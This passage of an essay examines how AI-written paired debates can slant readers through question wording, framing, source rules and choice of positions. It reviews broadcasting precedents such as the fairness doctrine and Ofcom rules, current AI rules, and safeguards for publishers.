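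The summaries added no information, and the other side's results were on the same page. Yet compared with seeing no summary, the benefits summary raised attitudes by 0.38 points on a six-point scale, and the harms summary lowered them by 0.40. The two groups therefore differed by almost 0.8 points, although both had the same twelve results in front of them. The summaries affected people's intentions less, and only the harms summary clearly changed them. Participants could not click on the results, so they had less opportunity than real searchers to look past the summary. A debate would also let each side object, but if the question is about harms, objecting that the discussion ignores the benefits can sound evasive.

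A better question for most parents would be "Do routine childhood vaccines prevent more serious illness than they cause?" Both sides would then have to compare the same two quantities, and neither could win by listing examples. The question is still not fully neutral, because it is about children in general, and the answer may differ for a child with a known allergy to an ingredient. The general answer is also settled, so there may be no good reason to debate it at all.

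### Accurate text can still shift opinions

Emphasis can influence people even when they aren't reading an argument. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, asked 1,912 Americans to read short accounts of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. The accounts came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, which wrote one version in its usual way, one with a liberal framing and one with a conservative framing. All were factually accurate.

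Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Account | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o's usual version | 3.57 |
| Liberal framing | 3.67 |

The difference between the two deliberate framings was about 0.3 points, which is modest on a five-point scale, but the accounts were brief, the events were distant, and nobody was trying to persuade the reader. The liberal framing influenced liberals, moderates and conservatives alike, while the conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives. GPT-4o's usual version also moved opinions slightly, so a publisher may introduce a slant without intending to. The experiment covered only two events and one model, and it measured opinions, not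 beliefs about facts.

Checking each sentence for accuracy is not enough for a publisher, since the question itself may be slanted. A debater can sometimes point out an opponent's slanted description, but neither side can easily fix a slanted question, because both have agreed to answer it.

### Could readers or the AI write the question instead?

When readers type in their own question, their wording often reflects what they already believe. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked participants to look up the health effects of caffeine. One searched for "caffeine negative effects" and others for "benefits of caffeine". According to Scientific American, generally fewer than 10% of participants chose slanted terms knowingly.

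People who asked chatbots also came away with stronger beliefs in the direction of their question, even though the answers often briefly mentioned the opposing view, Tulane University reports. Suggesting that people consider other perspectives or search again made little difference, but changing the search engine or chatbot to give broader results, however narrow the question, did work. This supports showing people more than one side, but it also means that a debate tool should widen a reader's question before it assigns the sides. Someone who types "vaccine side effects" would then get a debate about both the risks and the benefits.

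An AI could do this rewording, but it may add its own slant. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine models to improve social media posts while keeping their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, mostly in similar directions across companies. Google's Gemma, for example, made posts on feminism more favourable to it, whichever side the writer was on. Using a second model to check the first would therefore catch fewer problems than if their slants were unrelated.

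The wording may also affect how well the AIs argue. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, found that models tend to agree with whatever statement they receive, regardless of the subject. If this carries over to assigned sides, "Vaccines are safe" would slightly favor the AI defending vaccines, and "Vaccines are unsafe" would slightly favor the critic. A publisher could check by running each debate under both wordings, with different readers. Readers should reach the same conclusion about vaccines either way, so any consistent difference comes from the wording.

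### Which two positions stand for the disagreement?

Many disagreements have more than two sides, and choosing two of them changes where the middle seems to be. Suppose the best estimate is that the world will warm by 3 degrees this century, and one side of a debate defends it. Readers who settle halfway between the two sides would conclude 1.5 degrees if the opponent predicts no warming and 4.5 degrees if the opponent predicts 6, even if the scientific case is the same in both debates. Real readers won't split the difference so exactly, but an extreme opponent can pull them away from the evidence without winning any of the arguments.

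The two positions in a debate can also leave out the correct answer. If one AI argues that "masks stop infection" and the other that "masks are useless", neither argues that masks reduce the risk by an amount that depends on the mask and how people wear it. Each AI can refute the other, and a reader persuaded by both refutations has no answer left to choose.

The opposite mistake is to pair positions that don't conflict. Lewis argued in his column that callousness was central to the second Trump administration. Insights offered opposing views, including that supporters see limits on birthright citizenship and refugee admissions as protecting American workers. Someone could accept both statements, since a policy can protect workers and still be callous. Before running a debate, an editor can check that one side claims something the other denies, so that the two AIs don't argue about different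 things.

### Which sources may each side use?

A rule about which sources may be cited can favor one side even when it applies equally to both. If both sides may cite anything, the side defending the false claim can choose from many misleading pages, as in the COVID-19 debates. If both may cite only published research, the side with a long scientific record has the advantage. That is usually right when the claim is settled, but during a new outbreak the rule could exclude the first reliable reports from hospitals, which appear before any journal article.

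Citations also need checking. According to Reilly, Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, reviewed Insights and found that it sometimes relied on poor sources and sometimes cited articles for points they did not contain. A reader who sees footnotes beside both sides' claims may assume that both have similar support.

Instructions about what kind of material to look for can also tilt the result. The social network X has an "Explain this post" button, which makes its chatbot Grok add three sentences of context to a user's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran X's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion, half from each side. For posts that favoured abortion rights, 35% of Grok's sentences supported the post and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion, most supported the post and 4% opposed it.

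The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Removing the one that told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives" eliminated most of the imbalance, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. That guideline does not mention abortion, so someone reading it might not have predicted this effect. The audit measured what Grok wrote, not what users believed afterwards, and another AI classified the sentences. Still, it suggests that publishing the instructions for a debate, though useful, isn't enough to show which side they favour, and that someone also has to test them on many examples.

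### When should a claim get a debate?

A publisher could reduce these problems by debating a factual claim only if it meets four conditions:

1. **Evidence could settle it.** Value questions can have debates too, but the publisher shouldn't present those as correcting anyone.
2. **Experts really disagree.** At least one in ten of the people who study the question, say, should doubt the majority answer.
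3. **The doubters have evidence that others can check.** Repeating a point that researchers have already tested and rejected doesn't count.
4. **Both sides can argue honestly.** Each must have a case that needs no false statements and doesn't depend on hiding a fact that would change most readers' minds.

The claim that mask mandates greatly reduced infections across whole populations would meet the conditions. "The Klan was not a hate movement" fails the second condition and probably the others. "Vaccines cause autism" fails the second and third. "Vaccines have serious side effects" fails the fourth because nobody can honestly argue against it. A publisher should explain that claim instead.

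The second condition matters most and is also the easiest to criticize. The one-in-ten threshold is arbitrary, good surveys of experts exist for few questions, and somebody has to decide who counts as an expert. Most seriously, experts have sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

### The doctors who were right about ulcers

In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Two Australians, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, proposed that a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* was largely responsible. In 1984 they reported in the medical journal The Lancet that they had found it in nearly all of their patients with ulcers of the duodenum, just below the stomach. Few specialists believed them. Ten years later, an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacterium, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren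 won a Nobel Prize.

A publisher applying the four conditions in 1984 would have turned the claim down. The claim met three of them, since evidence could settle it, the doubters had results that others could check, and both sides could argue honestly. It failed the fourth because far fewer than one in ten specialists would have agreed with the doubters. For years, patients who might have asked their doctors about antibiotics would not have heard about the claim from this publisher.

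Dropping the second condition would fix this case but also let in mistaken claims. In 1998 The Lancet published another small study by doctors with an unpopular idea. It suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The two papers would have looked alike to most readers, though a specialist could have noticed that Marshall and Warren had compared patients with and without ulcers, while the autism paper described 12 children and had no comparison group. The difference became obvious only as other researchers tested the claims. Trials showed that ulcers returned less often after antibiotics removed the bacterium, whereas large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism. The Lancet retracted the 1998 paper in 2010.

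One compromise is to debate a minority claim that meets the other three conditions, but under a more modest question. In 1984 that question could have been "Is there enough evidence to justify a trial of antibiotics for ulcers?" The right answer was yes, even for someone who thought the theory would probably fail. The publisher would set a date to revisit the question, and would hold a debate on the theory itself once independent results supported it.

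The same compromise would have been riskier in 1998. It was reasonable to ask whether researchers should investigate the vaccine, and they did, but a public debate could have frightened parents long before the results came in. A child who misses the vaccine can die of measles, while an ulcer patient who hears about a proposed trial loses very little. A publisher should therefore ask for stronger evidence for claims that would be dangerous to act on if they were false.

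Even good conditions will admit many false claims, because most minority views in science are wrong. Suppose 5 in every 100 are right, and a publisher's conditions admit 60% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. For every 100 views it considered, the publisher would debate 3 right ones and 9 or 10 wrong ones, so about three-quarters of the minority views it presented would be false. Readers would need to know this, and every such debate should state how few experts accept the claim.

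## Who should decide which claims are debated, and under what rules?

A publisher should probably choose the claims, under written rules that outsiders can check. A mistake by an AI company or a government would affect far more readers, who would find it harder to go elsewhere. But publishers can be careless too, as the Los Angeles Times was when it let software pick the opposing views, so the rules matter more than who applies them.

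| Question-setter | Main advantage | Typical failure | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Can fix a problem in every conversation at once | Protects its sales and government contracts | Companies' own tests of political neutrality |
| Publisher or platform | Has editors and a reputation to lose | Picks what suits its owner or attracts clicks | The Los Angeles Times's Insights |
| Government regulator | Can bind everybody and answers to elected politicians | Helps those politicians against their critics | US and British broadcasting rules |
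| Randomly selected citizens | Have no business or career to protect | Depend on whoever briefs them | Deliberative polls |
| The user | Gets an answer to what they want to know | Asks a slanted question | Search engines and petition websites |

Letting users choose does the least harm when one person privately asks an AI for both sides, because nobody else sees a badly worded question. It is riskier when many users choose together. The UK Parliament, for example, considers debating any petition that gets 100,000 signatures on its website. This helps people who can't afford lobbyists, but it favours whoever organises best, and a false claim with devoted followers could easily get more support than a dull true one.

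If an AI company chooses which claims are debated, a few employees decide for everyone. The company also has a reason to treat a settled claim as open when a powerful politician disputes it, because it sells to people of all parties and often wants government contracts.

### The American fairness doctrine

From 1949 to 1987, American radio and television stations had to follow a rule called the fairness doctrine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine*, stations had to give reasonable airtime to controversial issues of public importance and let people with contrasting views be heard on them.

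The station chose the issues, identified the opposing views and found suitable people to present them, at its own expense if no sponsor would pay. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed stations, judged whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith, not which side was right. A station that hadn't might have to give the missing view free airtime or, in the worst case, lose its licence.

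The FCC's fairness doctrine had no explicit exception for settled claims, though it only required stations to include views held by "responsible elements" of the community. A station could cite that phrase to exclude a fringe view, but a cautious station could not be sure the FCC would agree.

In 1969 the Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion*. A Pennsylvania station had broadcast an attack on the writer Fred Cook and refused him time to reply. The Court reasoned that there were too few radio frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so the government could make those who had one share it. The Court added that it might reconsider if the doctrine reduced coverage of controversial issues.

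By 1985 the FCC had concluded that this was happening. Two years later it stopped enforcing the doctrine, arguing that it violated free speech and that the growing number of stations had made it unnecessary. An appeals court upheld the FCC's decision without ruling on whether the doctrine was constitutional.

### Did the doctrine discourage controversial coverage?

The rule discouraged some coverage. Most enforcement concerned stations that had covered an issue but left out a view. Stations rarely got into trouble for ignoring an issue, so that was the safest choice. One station in Southern California dropped a series on religious cults that it had already spent money preparing, because it feared the cost of a complaint.

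*"Chilling" the Internet?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998) describes a larger example. Before a California vote on a glass recycling scheme, the drinks industry bought advertisements against the scheme. Supporters contacted 500 stations and demanded that any station running the advertisements give them twice as much airtime for free. Two-thirds of the stations then refused the advertisements, so voters heard less from the industry, and the supporters got no free airtime from those stations.

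Hazlett and Sosa also found that the share of AM radio stations with a news, talk or public affairs format rose from 4.3% in 1975 to 27.6% in 1995. Nearly 21 percentage points of that increase came after 1987. They take this as strong evidence that the doctrine had been suppressing such programmes.

The timing supports them, but the doctrine ended on FM radio in the same year, and the share there rose only from 4.6% to 7.4% over the whole period. Hazlett and Sosa point out that AM's poorer sound matters less for talk than for music. But that also means AM stations may have turned to talk because they were losing music listeners to FM, where the number of stations doubled in those 20 years. The count also can't show whether the new programmes covered controversial issues or whether listeners heard both sides. The individual cases are stronger evidence that the doctrine silenced some coverage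 than the totals are of how much it silenced.

Politicians also used the doctrine against their critics without having to ban anything, according to *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (Samples and Matzko, 2020), which opposes bringing back this kind of regulation. In 1963 the Kennedy White House secretly organised a committee to demand airtime from stations that had broadcast attacks on its nuclear test ban treaty. The next year, the Democratic National Committee used complaints to obtain about 1,700 free broadcasts in the last weeks of the election campaign. Richard Nixon's staff later pressured the television networks, and one staff member reported that network executives were "accommodating, cordial and almost apologetic".

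A law that made websites publish an opposing case for every contested claim could have similar effects. AI would remove one of the old burdens, because it can write an opposing case in seconds and the case wouldn't use up airtime. But a website would still have to deal with complaints that it had chosen the wrong opponent or written the opponent's case badly, and it could avoid those complaints by not covering the claim.

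### British due impartiality

British broadcasters have a legal duty of "due impartiality", which the regulator Ofcom enforces. *Section five* of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code defines "due" as appropriate to the subject and the programme, so a broadcaster need not give every view equal time. On major political controversies and matters of public policy, it must include a wide range of significant views and give each due weight. It must not misrepresent facts. Under an earlier law, the *Broadcasting Act 1990*, broadcasters did not have to show "absolute neutrality on every issue" or treat basic democratic values as just another opinion.

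In Britain, as in the United States, the broadcaster chooses the subject and the regulator checks afterwards. The British rules handle settled claims better, because they let a broadcaster give a poorly supported view little time or none. News on any subject must be duly impartial, but for other programmes the duty covers only political and industrial controversies and public policy, so it may not cover a documentary that denies settled science.

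In 2007, Channel 4 showed *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a film that disputed the role of human activity in climate change. The Independent reported that Ofcom applied the impartiality rules only to the last of the film's five parts, where it found a breach. Ofcom judged that the first four parts were not about a political controversy or current policy. It accepted that the film contained inaccuracies but did not find that the film had misled viewers seriously enough to cause harm or offence.

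The decision avoided one kind of false balance, because broadcasters don't have to find an opponent on a question they treat as settled. But it left viewers with little protection from a one-sided case for the false claim. A rule for AI debate would need to address both problems.

Another difficulty is that one side may not take part. In February 2024 the channel GB News let Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answer questions from a studio audience. Ofcom found that he had a "mostly uncontested platform" before an election and fined the channel £100,000. GB News said it had planned similar programmes with other party leaders, but that Labour put its appearance on hold once Ofcom began investigating. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) reports that the High Court upheld the fine on 4 December 2026 because the channel had no other plan for achieving balance. GB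 News is considering an appeal.

Members of the public asked the questions in that programme, but this did not make it balanced. A publisher of AI debates can avoid the scheduling problem by putting both cases on the same page at the same time, which is easier when neither side has to accept an invitation.

A regulator can also do too little. The former Guardian editor Alan Rusbridger doubted that Ofcom was checking GB News against the rules, so 20 experienced journalists checked 15 hours of the channel's programmes themselves (Rusbridger, 2026, *GB News seems to have become Reform TV*). A former head of standards at Ofcom has also accused it of a "two tier" approach (Mortimer, 2026, *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*).

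*Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality* (Barnett, 2026) recounts that when a member of Parliament put such criticism to Ofcom's new chair, the chair replied that two of the critics should set up a left-wing version of GB News. This would balance the market as a whole by giving each side a channel, but most people would then watch the channel they agree with, which paired arguments are meant to prevent.

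### Who approves a balanced briefing?

Deliberative polls are the closest precedent for showing ordinary people carefully balanced arguments. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, proposed them in the late 1980s. They usually work like this:

1. Organisers survey a random sample of the public on an issue.
2. Participants receive a written briefing with background facts and the main arguments for and against each option.
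3. They discuss it in small groups with neutral moderators, and put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
4. They answer the same survey again.

An advisory committee reviews the briefing before anyone else sees it. The organisers choose its members to represent the competing sides. When Texas electricity companies held such polls in the 1990s, the committees included environmental and consumer groups as well as energy interests. People who disagree about the answer must therefore agree that the briefing is fair and accurate, which is a much stricter check than an AI company or a newspaper applies to its own work.

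This method works best for value questions, where each side knows its own case better than any neutral editor. It is riskier for settled claims. If a committee on vaccines and autism includes someone who believes they are linked, that person can refuse to approve a briefing that says the evidence rules out a link. If the committee excludes such people, believers will say it was rigged. Either way, the organisers make the important decision when they choose who sits on the committee.

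Participants in a deliberative poll do not usually choose its subject. In Belgium's German-speaking region, however, a permanent council of 24 citizens has chosen the subjects for new citizens' assemblies since 2019. Most council members have previously served in one of these randomly selected assemblies. A publisher could set up a similar council to choose which value questions to debate and to check their wording.

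Such a council should not vote on which factual claims are settled. If 40% of the public holds a false belief, there is about a 21% chance that at least half of a random panel of 24 will hold it too. Discussion with experts would reduce this risk, but surveying the relevant experts would be cheaper and more reliable.

### What do current rules for AI require?

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order about the language models that federal agencies buy, printed in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It sets two conditions:

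- **Truth-seeking.** On factual questions, models must put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them. A company can meet this condition by disclosing the judgments, for example in the model's published instructions.

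This is roughly the distinction between settled claims and value questions. However, the order also classifies some ideas as ideology, including unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether people's unconscious attitudes affect whom they hire is partly a question of fact that researchers can study. The president classified it as ideology by decree, and a later president could do the same with a different list of ideas.

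*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the guidance for agencies, followed on 11 December 2025. New contracts must include both conditions, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report answers that break the conditions. Agencies may also ask a company for the results of its own bias tests, such as pairs of questions on political topics. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for applying the guidance to its contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the White House renews it.

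If a federal health agency bought an AI model to run public debates about vaccines, both of the order's conditions would apply to that model. The order does not apply to what newspapers publish or to chatbot output to the public.

The companies' rules make a similar distinction. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them to present significant views fairly where people disagree, and to give more attention to those that reliable evidence supports. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks for balance on questions where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. It rules out false balance and tells Claude to speak plainly when the evidence is clear. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to be able to express both sides of a contentious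 issue, but it did not discuss settled claims.

Each company also tests its models. Anthropic, for instance, gives Claude pairs of requests from opposite political sides and checks whether it helps both equally well. Stray and colleagues criticise such tests for opaque methods, for considering only the American divide between liberals and conservatives, and for not asking people to judge the answers. The criticism about opaque methods is less fair to Anthropic, which has published its test questions and grading instructions. None of these tests measures whether users end up with accurate beliefs.

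Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour, if this seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban would almost certainly not cover an ordinary pair of opposing arguments, labelled as such, but it might cover an AI told to invent medical evidence so that readers refuse a treatment.

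The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. People must be able to tell that they are talking to an AI, and anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that an AI wrote it. Publishers don't have to disclose this if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper whose editors check each debate could therefore publish it without a label, although readers would still need one to know that the false side may not be anyone's real opinion.

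The Act does not distinguish between settled claims and value questions. None of these American, European or company rules specifies who should pick the questions for a public debate. The companies choose the questions they test themselves on, as the American guidance allows.

### Government power and company power

The main objection to letting a government choose the claims is that it has an interest in the answers. If officials can decide which claims need an opponent, they can make criticism of their policies look doubtful and leave their own claims unopposed. The broadcasting cases show that even indirect power is enough to do this, because a company that needs a licence will try to please whoever grants it.

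As supporters of such rules can point out, the fairness doctrine as written added speech and did not ban any view, but some stations responded by broadcasting less. A rule like this for newspapers would also be unconstitutional in the United States. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from people they had attacked. Courts have since refused to apply the argument about scarce frequencies to the internet, so a similar rule for websites would probably fail too.

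Buying AI is different because a government needs some way to choose what it buys. However, a company may not want to maintain separate models for the government and everyone else. Stray and colleagues write that AI companies responded to the White House order by tuning their models using neutrality tests. If so, a rule about government purchases is already changing what the public reads.

The objection to company control is that a few unelected firms, which can change their rules overnight, would decide what millions of people regard as open to debate. In *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court held that the rights of viewers and listeners mattered more than those of broadcasters, and one could argue that the rights of AI users likewise matter more than those of AI companies. Magarian complains in *Substantive Media Regulation* (2008) that regulators and courts have since let the market take priority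 over such concerns.

One reply is that people can switch to another AI, which they could not do if the government chose for everyone. This reply is good when companies make different choices, but weaker when their models share the same slant, as nine models did when researchers asked them to improve social media posts. Another reply is that companies have free-speech rights of their own. But a right to choose the questions doesn't entitle a company to hide how it chose them, and readers can't correct for a bias they don't know about.

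Government power is the more serious danger, because a government can punish those who disagree with it and can also pressure the companies. Under a reasonable division of work, many competing publishers would choose the subjects, surveys of experts would determine which factual claims are settled, and randomly selected citizens would review the wording of value questions. Governments would at most require publishers to disclose how they run their debates. A partisan publisher could still run partisan debates, but other publishers could answer it.

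### Safeguards that outsiders can check

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A public list of questions, with reasons | Secretly favouring one side's topics | A bias that the publisher and its critics share |
| A published evidence threshold | Exceptions for claims the publisher likes | Mistakes by the experts |
| A log of wording changes | Quietly rewording a question to change the result | A slant in the original wording |
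| An appeal route | Errors that somebody notices and reports | Errors nobody notices |
| Independent tests of effects on belief | Continuing a debate that misleads readers | Harm before the test, or effects too small to detect |
| Disclosure of who pays | Secret sponsorship | Bias that has nothing to do with money |

The published list of questions should include those the publisher turned down. Otherwise, outsiders could see that a website had debated one party's false beliefs more often than the other's, but not whether it had rejected good questions about the other party's beliefs. Stray and colleagues provide a model for what else to publish. They listed all 20 of their issues, explained how they used national surveys to choose them, and gave the source of each of their 200 test questions.

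An evidence threshold works only if the publisher sets it before considering any particular claim. It should specify which experts count, how recent a survey must be and what happens when no survey exists. Critics can then dispute the threshold, which is more useful than arguing about every claim separately.

The log should show the old and new wording of each question, the date and the reason for the change. It should also cover the instructions to the two AIs, because a publisher could leave the question unchanged and tell one side to argue less forcefully. A fixed text is much easier to check than a new debate written for each visitor, which would require the publisher to save every version.

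Appeals need protection from organised campaigns like the one over the California recycling vote. The publisher should consider each argument once, however many people send it, and publish its answer. Someone other than the person who chose the question should decide the appeal. Meta's Oversight Board is a partial precedent. It can overturn the company's decisions about individual posts, though Meta funds it through a trust. Meta can also reject the board's advice on general policy, so the board is better at correcting single mistakes than at changing the rules that cause them.

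Independently testing what readers believe is the most valuable safeguard and the most expensive. Suppose a debate lowers the share of readers who are right about a claim from 80% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, researchers would need about 1,100 people who read the debate and 1,100 who did not. Few publishers could afford a test that large for every debate, but they could test a random sample. If 10 of a publisher's 50 debates were misleading, a random sample of 10 would include at least one of them about 92% of the time. The publisher must not know in advance which debates the researchers will test, or it could take more care with those.

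Who appoints the testers also matters. Rusbridger is a prominent critic of GB News and chose the journalists who assessed it, so the channel's supporters have an easy reason to dismiss the findings. A publisher and its critics could each appoint half of the testers and agree on the method before seeing any results.

Disclosure of funding would have exposed the committee that the Kennedy White House secretly organised in 1963, but it would not have shown whether the committee's arguments were right. Readers may also reject a sound argument because they dislike whoever paid for it. If an AI company lets a newspaper use its models for free, the newspaper should disclose that too, particularly when the debate is about regulating AI.
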